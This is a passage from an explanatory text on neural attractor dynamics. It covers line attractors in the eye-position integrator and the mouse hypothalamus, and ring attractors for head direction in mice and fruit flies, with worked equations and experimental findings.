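A line attractor lets a circuit hold any value in a continuous range, such as an eye position 12 degrees to the left, whereas a choice between two options needs only two stable states. Input moves the activity along the line, and these movements add up, so the circuit can also keep a running total.

### How feedback lengthens a memory

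The single unit with a self-connection of 2 always settled at one of two rates because its response curve flattened out. Suppose instead that the unit responds in direct proportion to its input. With a self-connection of strength w, it follows

τ dx/dt = −x + wx + I = −(1 − w)x + I

Without input, x fades as e^(−(1 − w)t/τ). This is the decay of a unit with no feedback and a longer time constant:

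τ_eff = τ/(1 − w)

For τ = 100 milliseconds, the results are:

| Feedback w | Behaviour without input | Activity left after 10 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Decays, time constant 0.1 s | None |
| 0.9 | Decays, time constant 1 s | Less than 0.01% |
| 0.98 | Decays, time constant 5 s | 14% |
| 0.99 | Decays, time constant 10 s | 37% |
| 1 | Stays where it is | 100% |
| 1.01 | Grows by a factor of 2.7 every 10 s | 272% |

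At w = 1 the leak and the feedback cancel, so dx/dt = I/τ. Without input, every value of x is a fixed point. With input, x equals its starting value plus the integral of the input divided by τ. An input of 20 that lasts 50 milliseconds raises x by 10, a second one raises it by another 10, and an input of −20 for the same time lowers it by 10. The unit holds each total until the next input arrives. At w = 0.99 the unit still adds up its inputs, but the effect of each input fades over about 10 seconds, which makes it a leaky integrator.

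The table also shows that this design is fragile, because a 1 per cent change in w either halves how long the memory lasts or makes it permanent. Khona and Fiete contrast this design with the usual models of ring and torus attractors, which need a precise pattern of weights but not a precise overall strength.

In a network, the feedback has to cancel the leak for one pattern of activity and fall short of it for all the others. If the weight matrix W is symmetric, it has N eigenvectors at right angles to one another. These are patterns v_k that the connections rescale without changing their shape, so that Wv_k = λ_k v_k. Let c_k be the amount of pattern k in the current activity. Then

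τ dc_k/dt = −(1 − λ_k)c_k + v_k·I

Each pattern behaves like a single unit with feedback λ_k, and it receives only the part of the input that points along it. If one eigenvalue is 1 and the rest are well below 1, the other patterns die out quickly and the activity settles on a line, at a point that records the integral of one component of the input. (With asymmetric weights, the input direction that the network integrates generally differs from the direction of the line. Theorists call it the selection vector.)

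The two-group decision circuit can hold and add up a graded quantity if its rates stay away from the extremes at which it would settle on a choice. With self-excitation of 0.5 and cross-inhibition of 0.49, the difference between the groups' rates has an eigenvalue of 0.99 and lasts about 10 seconds, while their sum has an eigenvalue of 0.01 and lasts about 0.1 seconds.

### The eye-position integrator

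Animals shift their gaze in quick jumps called saccades. Neurons in the brainstem trigger each jump with a short burst of spikes that tracks the eye's velocity (Inagaki and Hirata, 2015, *Different roles for ipsilateral positive feedback and commissural inhibitory networks*). To keep the eye in its new position, the muscles need a steady signal proportional to position, which is the integral of velocity over time. The oculomotor integrator, a brainstem circuit found in vertebrates from fish to primates, supplies that signal for horizontal eye movements. Khona and Fiete list it and the head-direction circuit among the first systems studied as continuous attractors.

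Each neuron in the circuit fires faster the further the eyes turn towards its preferred side, and it keeps firing at the new rate after the burst ends. This happens even in the dark, when the animal cannot see where it is looking, so visual feedback cannot be the source of the memory. Saccades push the activity slightly off the line, but it quickly returns, so the circuit passes the return test.

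Two experiments indicate that the network, rather than any single neuron, holds the memory. Injecting a brief current into one neuron does not make it keep firing, so these cells are not switches or integrators on their own. Drugs that block synapses make the circuit leaky, as the formula predicts. In a circuit with τ = 100 milliseconds and w = 0.99, losing 5 per cent of the feedback would shorten the memory from 10 seconds to 1.7 seconds.

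Experimenters have also altered the tuning without touching the brain, by surrounding fish with projected scenery that moved as if their eyes were drifting when they were not. With training, the circuit changed its feedback to correct the apparent error, which made the eyes really drift. Okamura, Baker and Hirata (2011), in *Monocular eye position specificity in the oculomotor neural integrator*, describe the possible results in goldfish with the expression 1/(s + *a*), engineers' notation for an integrator with leak *a*. In the one-unit model, *a* = (1 − w)/τ. Training can produce a positive *a*, which makes the eyes drift back towards the centre, or a negative *a*, which makes them drift away from it. This suggests that the animal normally uses visual errors to keep *a* close to zero, which would explain how a circuit with such a narrow tolerance works. *Lyapunov theory demonstrating a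 fundamental limit on the speed of systems consolidation* models one way this might happen, in which the cerebellum learns the correction first and the integrator's own connections take it over later.

The wiring also fits, since electron microscopy has shown that integrator neurons on the same side of the brain excite one another, while connections across the midline are mainly inhibitory, as in the two-group circuit above. In *Predicting modular functions and neural coding of behavior*, Vishwanathan, Sood and colleagues (2024) mapped the synapses of a larval zebrafish's brainstem and found a module of strongly connected neurons that controls eye movements. The connections within this module form two cycles of three blocks each, and a circuit needs a cycle for its activity to feed back into itself.

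All of this is consistent with more than one circuit. Gonçalves, Arrenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Optogenetic perturbations reveal the dynamics of an oculomotor integrator*, showed that there are many line-attractor models of the integrator, which differ in the balance of excitation and inhibition. In the two-group circuit, for example, self-excitation of 0.9 with cross-inhibition of 0.1 holds the difference between the groups indefinitely, and so does self-excitation of 0.1 with cross-inhibition of 0.9. But if an experimenter excites both groups equally, the disturbance fades with a time constant of 500 milliseconds in the first circuit and 56 milliseconds in the second. Pushing activity off the line can therefore reveal differences in wiring that ordinary eye movements do not.

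The brain may also use more than one line attractor to hold eye position. Inagaki and Hirata cite experiments in which the ability to hold a position changed separately for the nasal and temporal halves of an eye's range, which suggests at least two integrators.

### Fitting a line attractor to recordings

The eye integrator has an obvious input and output, so researchers knew which quantity to look for. In most circuits they don't know this in advance, so they infer the dynamics by fitting a model. In *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*, Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023) fitted a recurrent switching linear dynamical system (rSLDS) to data from calcium imaging, in which a fluorescent protein brightens when a neuron is active.

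The model replaces the brightness y of all the recorded neurons with a few hidden numbers x:

y_t = Cx_t + d + noise

x_t = A_z x_(t−1) + V_z u_t + b_z + noise

The matrix C specifies how much each neuron contributes to each hidden dimension, and u is any measured input. The label z selects one of several sets of linear rules, each with its own matrix A. "Recurrent" means that the chance of switching between rules depends on x. Different regions of state space can therefore have different rules, and together these linear rules approximate a curved flow. The fit does not use behavioral labels.

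An eigenvalue λ of A gives the fraction of activity in its pattern that survives from one frame to the next. The time constant, in frames, is

τ = |1/log|λ||

Nair and colleagues also compute a line attractor score, the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the longest time constant to the second longest. A score of 2 means that the slowest dimension has a time constant four times as long as the next.

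A small error in the eigenvalue λ greatly changes the estimated time constant. At 10 frames per second, an eigenvalue of 0.999 gives a time constant of 100 seconds, while 0.998 gives 50 seconds. The encounters between males that Nair and colleagues analysed lasted 5.1 minutes on average, only about three times as long as a 100-second time constant. Because the formula uses absolute values, it also gives 1,000 frames for an eigenvalue of 1.001, where activity grows instead of decaying. The score depends only on the ratio between time constants, so 4 seconds and 1 second score as highly as 100 seconds and 25 seconds.

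The larger problem is that the model may leave out inputs. If unconnected cells respond to a smell that fades over 100 seconds and the model does not include the smell, the slow decay will appear in the fitted A. A good fit can predict how activity should respond to a perturbation, but only perturbing the cells can show whether the circuit is slow.

### Aggression in male mice

Nair and colleagues applied the model to cells carrying an oestrogen receptor in part of the ventromedial hypothalamus. Stimulating these cells makes male mice attack, and silencing them stops natural attacks. Yet few of them are active specifically during attacks, so it was unclear how they control the behaviour.

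In six males that met male intruders, one hidden dimension was much slower than the rest. Its time constant is given as over 50 seconds in the paper's summary and over 100 seconds in the main text. About 20 per cent of the neurons contributed to it, and it accounted for 19.5 per cent of the variance in activity. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average value was 0.30 while the mouse sniffed the intruder, 0.66 while it mounted him in a display of dominance, and 0.82 while it attacked. Bouts of attack lasted about 5 seconds, but activity stayed high in the pauses between them, so the dimension seemed to reflect how aggressive the mouse was rather than trigger each attack.

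The mice also differed from one another. Across 14 animals, those with longer time constants spent more of their time attacking (r² = 0.77).

Neurons in a neighbouring region, the medial preoptic area, also respond during mating and fighting, but fitting the same model to their activity in three mice revealed no slow dimension. This control suggests that the fitting procedure does not produce a line attractor wherever it is applied.

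Nair and colleagues perturbed the activity only by natural means. In some sessions, they removed the intruder and introduced another 30 to 60 seconds later. The second intruder's arrival drove activity off the line, but the activity soon returned to nearly the same point. A line attractor should produce this return, but a lingering smell or a slow signal from another region could also have held the activity at that position. Nair and colleagues acknowledged this and called for direct perturbation of the neurons.

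### Stimulating chosen cells

That experiment needs a microscope that can aim light at individual neurons, and the mouse's head must be fixed under it, so the mouse cannot fight. Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, instead had male mice watch two other males fight. In freely moving mice, watching and fighting produced similar slow dynamics, and about 70 per cent of the contributing neurons were the same.

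The researchers fitted a two-dimensional rSLDS to neural activity from nine head-fixed mice that watched other mice fight. They used the model's matrix C to pick out two sets of cells: integration cells, which contributed most to the slow dimension, and fast cells, which contributed most to the other. After removing the fighting mice, they stimulated five cells at a time in complete darkness, using 2-second pulses of light 20 seconds apart.

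Stimulating integration cells in eight mice raised activity along the slow dimension with each pulse. Activity then fell slowly and was still above its earlier level when the next pulse came, but the total stopped growing after the third pulse. Stimulating fast cells in seven mice pushed activity off the line, and it then returned to where it had been. Stimulating random cells that belonged to neither set did not move activity along the line or off it.

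In the most telling test, Vinograd and colleagues first used integration cells to move activity up the line, then used fast cells to push it off the line. Activity returned to the new position rather than the original baseline. If there were only one stable resting state, it would have gone back to baseline, so the result supports a range of stable or nearly stable positions.

They next stimulated integration cells one at a time. Other integration cells responded, but fast cells hardly did. The responding cells included some more than 50 micrometres away, where stray light should not have reached them. In about 36 per cent of pairs of integration cells, the influence was stronger than any measured from an integration cell to a fast cell.

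None of this shows that movement along the line makes a mouse more aggressive. The stimulation caused no obvious change in behaviour, and a head-fixed mouse could not have attacked. Vinograd and colleagues suggest that differences in connection strength might underlie differences in aggressiveness, since both correlate with the time constant of the line. Within a single group of animals, two correlations that strong would guarantee a positive correlation between connection strength and aggressiveness. But they measured the two correlations in different mice under different conditions.

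### Sexual receptivity in female mice

Liu, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor*, found similar dynamics in females, in a related set of cells in the same part of the hypothalamus. In 15 mice, the slowest dimension had an average time constant of 111 seconds and the next slowest 25. Activity along it climbed through successive bouts of mating, peaked just before the male ejaculated, and then dropped. A recurrent network fitted separately to the recordings had slow points in a similar arrangement, so the line is not peculiar to rSLDS. (A slow input that neither model included could still mislead both.)

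In the neural perturbation, Liu and colleagues used light to inhibit the region in three mice for 10 seconds at a time, one to three times per session, while recording from it. Activity left the line during the inhibition and afterwards returned to the nearest point on it, wherever on the line it had started. A model fitted only to the undisturbed periods predicted the path back. The inhibition was not aimed at chosen cells and mainly pushed activity off the line, so the experiment tests whether the line attracts activity but not whether the circuit would hold a new value.

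A second experiment instead interrupted the male by stimulating cells in his hypothalamus, which made him stop mating and keep away from the female for 1 to 5 minutes. Natural pauses averaged 14 seconds. In four females, activity along the line stayed high for minutes, so it does not need continuous contact, although the male was still in the cage and the female could presumably smell him. In some trials the male mated a great deal but the female showed little acceptance, and activity hardly rose, so contact alone was not enough to produce the climb.

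The line also depended on hormonal state. In four females recorded across the reproductive cycle, the line attractor score averaged 1.9 on receptive days and 0.05 on unreceptive ones, when the fitted model had a single point attractor. Removing the ovaries abolished the line, and hormone injections restored it. Among hormone-treated females with varying receptivity, activity along the line correlated with the time they spent accepting the male (r² = 0.62 over 50 trials in six mice). The same neurons can thus have different attractors on different days, so the invariance test should require the line to persist across sensory conditions within a hormonal state, but not necessarily across states.

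### Reward history in the habenula

In *Cell-type-specific population dynamics of diverse reward computations*, Sylwestrak, Jo and colleagues (2022) reported a line attractor in another deep structure, the habenula. In its medial part, cells that express the gene Tac1 became more active over a session as a mouse collected rewards. To test whether the mice used this signal, the researchers gave them two spouts, one that gave a reward 90 per cent of the time and one that did so 10 per cent of the time, and swapped them every 15 to 20 rewards. Silencing the cells for 2 seconds after the first lick on rewarded trials made the mice worse at following the swaps.

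They trained a recurrent network to reproduce the imaging data, rather than fitting an rSLDS, and then searched the network for fixed points. The network fitted to the Tac1 cells had a line of fixed points, and rewards moved its state along that line. A network fitted to a different type of habenula cell had a single point attractor. The Tac1 network also predicted that activity would climb faster when rewards were more likely, and separate recordings from mice confirmed this.

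Their perturbation is harder to interpret. After brief stimulation of the Tac1 cells, activity returned to its earlier baseline over seconds, without adding to the climb. Sylwestrak and colleagues had predicted this because a push in an arbitrary direction is nearly at right angles to the selection vector and so should hardly be integrated. But a circuit that merely copies a running total from elsewhere would respond in the same way. A lasting change after stimulation along the selection vector would be much stronger evidence for a line attractor, and they propose that experiment. They also note that changes in synapses or in the cells' excitability could store reward history without a line attractor. In that case the memory would be in the circuit's parameters, which the fitted model assumes are constant.

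### Slow feedback or slow parts

In the formula τ_eff = τ/(1 − w), a long memory can come from feedback w close to 1 or from a long τ. Even the eye integrator may rely partly on a long τ. *The performance of mind*, a 2026 review, notes that one type of receptor in that circuit makes synaptic currents last about 100 times longer. If this raised τ from 1 millisecond to 100, a 10-second memory would require w to be within 1 per cent of 1, instead of within 0.01 per cent.

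Vinograd and colleagues modelled the hypothalamus as a network of 1,000 spiking neurons, a fifth of them in an integration subnetwork. The network's time constant was τ_s/|1 − λ|, where τ_s is how long a synapse's effect lasts and λ is the largest eigenvalue of the weights. To match the mouse data, the time constant had to be 50 to 200 seconds. Networks with fast synapses did not reach that range at the connection densities tested. Networks whose synapses acted for about 20 seconds did, and with fast inhibition added, they reached it at the measured density of 36 per cent.

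According to the formula, fast synapses could hold the memory in principle, but only with very exact tuning. With τ_s = 0.1 seconds, a memory of 100 seconds requires λ = 0.999, and strengthening the connections by 1 per cent makes activity grow without limit. With τ_s = 20 seconds, it requires only λ = 0.8, and the same change lengthens the memory to 104 seconds. Slow chemistry provides the 20 seconds, and feedback lengthens this fivefold. Vinograd and colleagues suggest that this chemistry involves neuropeptides, signalling molecules that act through slow reactions inside the receiving cell. They cite later work by their group in which the line attractor and aggression both depended on receptors for oxytocin or vasopressin. They do not rule out a contribution from fast excitation.

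The slow parts alone, without feedback, could also produce activity that looks like integration and levels off after the third pulse. Suppose each pulse of light adds 1 unit of activity, which then fades with a time constant of 20 seconds. Pulses 20 seconds apart would produce peaks of 1, 1.37, 1.50 and 1.55. Vinograd and colleagues take the levelling off as a sign that the line has an end, but it does not establish that feedback is present.

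Their strongest argument for feedback is that, across eight mice, a longer fitted time constant correlated with a larger response in the other integration cells when one was stimulated (r² = 0.87). But they measured this response as its total area after the third pulse, and a response that fades slowly has a larger area even if the connections are no stronger. After the first pulse, when less activity had accumulated, r² was 0.59.

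The stimulation experiments exclude several simpler explanations. The fighting mice were gone and the observer was in the dark, so a slowly changing view of the fight cannot account for the steps. The light and the fluorescent protein cannot account for them either, because fast cells received the same treatment and their activity faded. It is also less likely that the integration cells are intrinsically slow, because when the mice were alone, spontaneous activity faded equally fast in both sets of cells. A loop through another brain region remains possible, because stimulation in the hypothalamus could start activity circulating through such a loop and produce the same steps.

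The three hypothalamic papers also share several authors and the same fitting method, so their agreement is not independent replication. A useful test would be to silence the integration cells completely for a few seconds. If fast feedback among these cells holds the value, silencing them should erase it, whereas a slow chemical signal or another region could restore it. The 10-second inhibition in females comes close to this test, but it mainly moved activity off the line, so the integration cells may have kept firing throughout.

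## Ring attractors for the sense of direction

A line attractor has two ends, which suits eye position, but an animal that keeps turning right ends up facing the way it started. Storing its heading therefore requires a closed loop, called a ring attractor. Rodents, flies and many other animals have neurons that seem to work this way. A head-direction cell fires when the animal's head points in the cell's preferred direction, regardless of where the animal is, and the preferred direction differs from cell to cell. If one imagines the cells arranged in a circle by preferred direction, the active ones form a single hump, called a bump, which moves round the circle as the animal turns. In the dark, the bump should stay in place while the animal is still, and it should never split, because an animal faces only one way at a time.

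### How a bump forms

Take N units whose preferred headings θ_j are evenly spaced round the circle. In the simplest ring model, the weight from unit k to unit j depends only on the difference between their preferred headings:

W_jk = (1/N)[J0 + J1 cos(θ_j − θ_k)]

J0 is negative and inhibits every unit equally. J1 is positive, so it adds excitation between units with similar headings and further inhibition between units with opposite ones. Each unit also receives the same constant input c, which favours no heading. The units are threshold-linear, meaning that a unit's rate equals its total input h_j when that is positive and is zero otherwise. The dynamics are then

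τ dh_j/dt = −h_j + Σ_k W_jk [h_k]⁺ + c

One fixed point has every unit equally active, at h = c/(1 − J0). To see whether it is stable, add a small ripple ε cos(θ_j − ψ), which peaks at some heading ψ. The J0 term ignores the ripple, because a ripple averages zero round the circle. The J1 term sends the same ripple back multiplied by J1/2, because cos² averages one half. The ripple therefore follows

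τ dε/dt = (J1/2 − 1)ε

The ripple grows into a bump if J1 is above 2, but dies away and leaves activity uniform if J1 is below 2. As in the single-unit memory, the outcome depends on whether feedback is stronger than leak, with J1/2 in place of the self-connection w.

The growth stops because units on the far side of the ring fall silent and no longer add to the feedback. With J1 = 4, the feedback on the ripple starts at 2. Once half the ring is silent, only half of the cos² terms remain, so the feedback falls to J1/4 = 1 and balances the leak. In a large ring, the input to the active half is then A cos(θ_j − ψ), with a peak of A = πc/|J0|. A larger J1 gives a narrower bump.

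The peak ψ can be any heading, since the weights depend only on differences between headings. If a bump centred on north is a steady state, rotating it by any number of units gives another steady state. If a push makes the bump too tall, the extra height dies out. A sideways push adds a sine-shaped pattern, and at J1 = 4 its feedback is also exactly 1, so the bump stays where the push left it.

### How turns and landmarks move it

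To follow the animal's turns, the ring needs a way to convert turning speed into movement of the bump. Khona and Fiete describe a design, copy-and-offset, that theorists have used for many integrators. The compass ring drives two copies of itself. One copy sends its activity back shifted clockwise by a small angle d, and the other sends it back shifted anticlockwise by the same angle. While the animal is still, the two pushes cancel. A clockwise turn raises the activity of the clockwise copy by a fraction u and lowers that of the other by the same fraction. If θ increases clockwise, their combined output is proportional to

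(1 + u)cos(θ − ψ − d) + (1 − u)cos(θ − ψ + d) = 2 cos d cos(θ − ψ) + 2u sin d sin(θ − ψ)

The cosine term on the right keeps the bump at its current position. The sine term excites units ahead of the peak and inhibits units behind it, which moves the bump forward. The sine term is proportional to u, so it disappears when the turn ends.

*Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables* (Noorman, Hulse and colleagues, 2024) combines both copies into one extra set of weights, (v/N) sin(θ_j − θ_k), where v represents turning speed. In a large ring, the bump then moves at v/(J1τ) radians per second. With J1 = 4, τ = 0.1 seconds and v = 0.4, the speed is 1 radian, or about 57 degrees, per second. The bump's position is thus the running sum of the animal's turns. Tracking heading or position by adding up one's own movements is called path integration.

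Any error in the turning signal adds up too, so the ring also needs landmarks. Suppose a landmark supplies an input I cos(θ_j − θ_L), strongest for the units that prefer the correct heading θ_L. If a is the height of the cosine part of the bump, the bump drifts towards θ_L according to

dψ/dt = (I/aτ) sin(θ_L − ψ)

If I = a/5 and τ = 0.1 seconds, a small error shrinks with a time constant of half a second. The pull is strongest at an error of 90 degrees and vanishes at 180, so a weak landmark signal can take a long time to correct a bump that points almost exactly the wrong way. A strong, narrow input can instead start a new bump at θ_L that suppresses the old one, so the represented heading jumps.

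### Head-direction cells in mammals

The first evidence came from recordings of a few cells at a time. When a rodent enters a new room, its head-direction cells may all change their preferred directions, but the difference between any two cells' preferred directions stays the same. A ring attractor requires this invariance. *Revealing neural correlates of behavior without behavioral measurements* cites earlier work showing that cells in two head-direction areas of the mouse, the anterodorsal nucleus of the thalamus and the postsubiculum, also keep their pairwise correlations during sleep.

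Recording more cells at once lets researchers look for the ring directly. Each tenth of a second of activity gives one point in state space, and researchers test whether the cloud of points has a hole through it. A two-dimensional plot may hide a hole or show one that isn't there, so they use persistent homology, which works in the full space. This method places a ball of radius r around every point and increases r. As the balls merge, they can enclose a hole, which closes once they are large enough to fill it. Noise produces many holes that close almost at once, but a hole that lasts over a wide range of radii reflects the cloud's overall shape.

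For example, 12 points spaced evenly on a circle of radius 1 lie 0.52 apart. Balls of radius r centred on these points first touch at r = 0.26, forming a loop that lasts until r = 1, when the balls reach the centre of the circle. The method counts connected pieces, loops and enclosed hollows. A ring has one piece, one loop and no hollows, while a torus, the shape that theory predicts for the position-coding grid cells, has one piece, two loops and one hollow.

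Khona and Fiete rank recordings from the thalamus of mice, which Fiete helped to analyse, among the most direct evidence for continuous attractors in any brain. The mice foraged freely, and the analysis included every recorded thalamic cell, whether or not it responded to heading. In one mouse's waking data, a single loop appeared at a radius of about 16 and lasted until about 43, in units of the square root of firing rate. The analysts then fitted a closed curve to the cloud of population states and marked off equal lengths along it, without using the measured heading. Position along the curve closely matched the angle of the mouse's head, apart from the arbitrary starting point and direction, so the ring passes the isometry test. Position on the ring also accounted for about 94 per cent of the covariation between cells.

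During REM sleep, when most dreaming occurs, the cloud formed essentially the same ring. *Revealing neural correlates of behavior without behavioral measurements* also reports a ring in both states, using a different method. The input-driven rings of O'Reilly-Shah and Selvitella do not easily explain the ring during sleep, because a sleeping mouse is not turning its head or looking at landmarks.

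In REM sleep, the stored heading wandered at random. In one mouse, its mean squared displacement grew by 1.1 square radians per second, a typical error of 60 degrees after one second. A matched ring model with independent noise in each cell drifted 20 to 50 times more slowly. Noise arriving through the turning input could account for the difference, since all of it pushes the bump along the ring. The ring therefore probably still received input from elsewhere in the brain during sleep, though an input that carries only turning signals does not determine which heading the network holds. *Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space* describes a related internal signal with a clear structure of its own. It points alternately left and right in time with the theta rhythm, a regular oscillation in this part of the brain, and continues to do so in REM sleep.

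The return test is less convincing in these data because nobody pushed the activity off the ring. States off the ring tended to move back towards it, whereas states on the ring had no preferred direction. Some of this return would appear even if the underlying activity never left the ring, because spike counts are noisy and a state that looks far from the ring in one time bin will usually look closer in the next.

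In deep, non-REM sleep the ring changed into a cone. Angle around the cone still corresponded to heading, but distance from the tip followed the overall firing rate, which rose and fell slowly. The ring model reproduces this if the constant input c is allowed to fluctuate, as expected from A = πc/|J0|. The order of the cells therefore persists throughout sleep, but the size of the ring varies in deep sleep because the input is no longer steady.

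It is not yet known which brain area generates the ring. *Local origin of excitatory–inhibitory tuning equivalence in a cortical network* found the same ring in the mouse postsubiculum, where the fast-firing inhibitory cells follow it as well as the head-direction cells do. But an area that only receives the heading signal would show the same activity. The thalamic data also do not show whether the dynamics arise in the thalamus or in a longer loop between areas.

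The gain that converts turning speed into movement of the bump is adjustable. Jayakumar, Sueoka and colleagues (2025), in *Synchronized path-integration recalibration but distinct landmark-control dynamics*, recorded head-direction cells together with hippocampal place cells and found that this gain recalibrated in step in the two populations. Landmarks controlled the two populations differently, so a shared compass does not fully determine hippocampal activity.

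### The compass of the fruit fly

The ring is visible in the fruit fly's anatomy. Its compass neurons, called EPG neurons, each fill one wedge of the ellipsoid body, a doughnut-shaped structure near the middle of the brain. Adjacent wedges represent neighbouring headings. Imaging published in 2015 showed a single bump of activity moving around the ellipsoid body while a head-fixed fly walked on a ball in virtual reality. The bump followed landmarks when the fly could see them. In the dark, it tracked the fly's own turns with growing error and stayed in place when the fly stood still.

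In *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017) then moved the bump with a laser. They gave the compass neurons a fluorescent activity sensor and a light-activated channel, and aimed the laser at one part of the doughnut for about a second while the fly was flying on a tether. A new bump grew under the laser and the old one faded. After they turned the laser off, the new bump settled to normal height and either stayed in place for several seconds or drifted slowly away.

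Pushing the bump along the ring can show whether these neurons help generate the activity or only copy it from elsewhere. After the push, the bump did not jump back to its old place. Kim and colleagues conclude that these neurons are an important part of the attractor, though other cell types presumably belong to it too.

When the researchers lit two places at once, they could always extinguish the bump at the first by raising the power at the second, so the neurons suppress one another. The bump also drifted to neighbouring places, as expected if neighbouring neurons excite each other. Simple winner-take-all competition, in which every neuron inhibits every other equally, predicts instead that noise should make the bump vanish and reappear at distant places. Vivek Jayaraman, who led the laboratory, called the circuit "the clearest, cleanest example that we have of a neural ring attractor"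 in the Simons Foundation's *In Fruit Fly Brain, A Ring for Navigation* (2017).

The experiment does not demonstrate path integration, however. In these tethered flying flies, the bump seldom followed turns in the dark, possibly because the tether deprives a fly of its normal sense of rotation. The evidence for integration comes from walking flies, which Turner-Evans, Wegener and colleagues studied with imaging and electrical recording in *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit*.

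The fly has the wiring that integration needs. Two populations of shift neurons, called PEN neurons, receive the heading from the compass neurons and send it back displaced, one population in each direction. Their activity depends on both heading and turning speed. Theorists had proposed this arrangement before anyone had traced the fly's circuit, and Khona and Fiete write that the fly implements it "quite literally". *Quantifying the cost of network computations to unpack structure-function relationships* (2026) calculates the most efficient input for rotating the bump in a model ring of 25 neurons. This input is stronger ahead of the bump and weaker behind it, the same shape as the sine term above, and the fly's two balanced shift populations are well suited to deliver it.

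Stimulating the shift neurons also changes the fly's behaviour. In *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila* (2025), a brief chemical stimulus to one type of shift neuron made the bump jump while the fly was walking steadily in one direction. The fly usually turned soon afterwards in the direction that would carry the bump back, and in 40 per cent of trials the bump returned to where it had been. The fly's actual heading had not changed when the bump jumped, so the fly evidently steers by the bump.

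(The insect circuit may do more than hold a heading. As of 2022, Khona and Fiete noted that nobody had mapped its full state space, and that some evidence links it to tracking position in two dimensions as well.)

### When the bump jumps, flows or splits

The same landmark, such as a visible bar, may correspond to one wedge of the ring in one fly and to a different wedge in another, so each fly has to learn the match. *Octopamine instructs head direction plasticity* (2025) describes the two routes into the compass. Turning signals come through the PEN neurons, and landmark signals come through ER neurons, whose synapses onto the compass neurons can change. In its account, the position of a band of weak synapses determines where the bump sits relative to the landmark. Octopamine, a signalling chemical in insects, guides the changes in these synapses. Experimenters have used optogenetics to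 teach flies an inverted match, so that the moving scene drove the bump the wrong way.

The compass can also use a landmark that is not visible, such as the wind. *A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila* (2026) recorded the compass while flies followed the edge of an odour plume in a steady wind. The bump stayed aligned with the fly's heading relative to the wind, and its height and width were nearly the same with and without odour. A ring attractor and a circuit driven purely by its inputs would behave alike under these conditions.

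Experiments in which visual and self-motion cues disagree are more revealing. Chen, Hua and colleagues (2026) note in their review, *Continuous attractor dynamics in spatial navigation*, that the bump may then follow a cue partway, jump or become unstable. They take this as a sign of attractor dynamics, since a linear filter would blend its inputs. But this rules out only the simplest alternative. Other circuits with strong inhibition could also choose between two cues, although their activity would not persist afterwards as the bump does.

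Kim and colleagues used jumps to work out how far the excitation in the ring spreads. When they suddenly moved a visible bar, the bump tended to flow to its new position after a short displacement and to jump after a long one. They compared the cosine ring with a local model, in which each neuron excites only its near neighbours and inhibition is uniform. Both models can hold a single bump in the dark and produce flows and jumps, but they differ in how strong an input a jump requires. In the cosine ring, a narrow input has to drive the new bump to more than twice its normal height, and higher still for longer jumps. In the local model, less than twice the normal height is enough, whatever the distance.

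The researchers measured this by lighting one wedge and then another, 90 or 180 degrees away. The laser power needed for a jump did not differ significantly between the two distances, and the bump under the laser stayed below twice its normal height. Both findings favour the local model. The bar experiment is less decisive, because the cosine ring can also match the observed share of jumps under looser assumptions about how the visual input varies. The cosine ring is the easiest to analyse, but the fly's effective connections are probably narrower than cosine weights.

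In the local model, a bump can also split without the attractor failing. A weak, narrow input opposite the bump creates a small second bump while the original remains. The two coexist only while the input is present, because states with several bumps are unstable without it. Two bumps in an animal that sees conflicting landmarks would therefore be consistent with a ring attractor, whereas two bumps that persisted in the dark would be evidence against one.

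### A continuous heading from a handful of neurons

The argument that a bump can rest anywhere assumed a large ring. With few units, rotating the pattern by one unit still gives a steady state, but there may be no steady state in between. The fly's compass has only 8 or 16 groups of neurons with distinct headings, depending on how one counts, so most theories predict that its bump would settle at 8 or 16 directions. They also predict that the bump would stay still during slow turns and move unevenly during fast ones.

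Noorman and colleagues looked for these faults in ten flies that walked on a ball in darkness. They compared the bump's position at the start and end of every pause longer than 0.3 seconds. Most drifts were close to zero, and the bump did not tend to collect at particular headings. Several flies also tracked turns about equally well at all headings. The slow calcium sensor and imperfect ball could blur small irregularities, but the circuit performed far better than its size suggested.

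They then showed that a small ring can hold a continuous heading if J1 takes one of a few exact values. The reason goes back to the sideways push, which a ring neither amplifies nor cancels when

(J1/N) Σ sin²(θ_k − ψ) = 1

where the sum covers only the active units. Take a ring of six, with units 60 degrees apart. If three are active and the bump sits on the middle one, the sines squared are ¾, 0 and ¾. They add up to 1.5, which gives J1 = 4. Two active units give J1 = 12, and four give J1 = 2.4. A ring of N units has N − 3 such values.

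At these values the ring is a chain of line attractors. As long as the same units stay active, a threshold-linear network is linear, and the condition above gives it an eigenvalue of zero, so the bump can rest anywhere along a short segment. At the end of the segment, one unit falls silent at the same moment another becomes active, and the next segment begins. With cosine weights, four units are enough for a complete ring.

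Between the special values the handover fails. With J1 = 3, the bump rests with three units active, and the rate at which it returns to its resting place is (3/4 − 1)/τ, or −2.5 per second for τ = 0.1 seconds. Halfway between resting places four units are active, and the rate is (3/2.4 − 1)/τ, or +2.5 per second, so the bump moves away. Each resting place controls 15 degrees on either side, where the pull back reaches 15 × 2.5 = 38 degrees per second. A slower turn only shifts the bump a little and leaves it stuck. The formulas in Noorman and colleagues' paper give these results for a ring of six:

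| J1 | Where the bump can rest | Slowest turn it follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.4 | Anywhere | No limit |
| 3 | Six headings, 60° apart | About 38° per second |
| 4 | Anywhere | No limit |
| 6 | Six headings, 60° apart | About 75° per second |
| 12 | Anywhere | No limit |

Faster turns do move the bump, but at an uneven speed. With J1 = 3 and a turn of 75 degrees per second, the bump moves at about 38 degrees per second where the landscape slows it and about 113 where the landscape speeds it up.

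Rings of any size need weights of the right shape, but a small ring also needs those weights to have an exact strength, as a line attractor does. The permitted error around a given value of J1 and the resistance to noise both grow in proportion to the number of units. Random errors in the weights can make some headings more stable than others, even in large rings.

Researchers don't yet know whether the fly relies on such exact tuning. The bump in real flies drifted less than the model predicts when it includes noise, which suggests that something the model leaves out, such as slow processes inside the neurons, helps hold the bump in place.

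### How the wiring could arise

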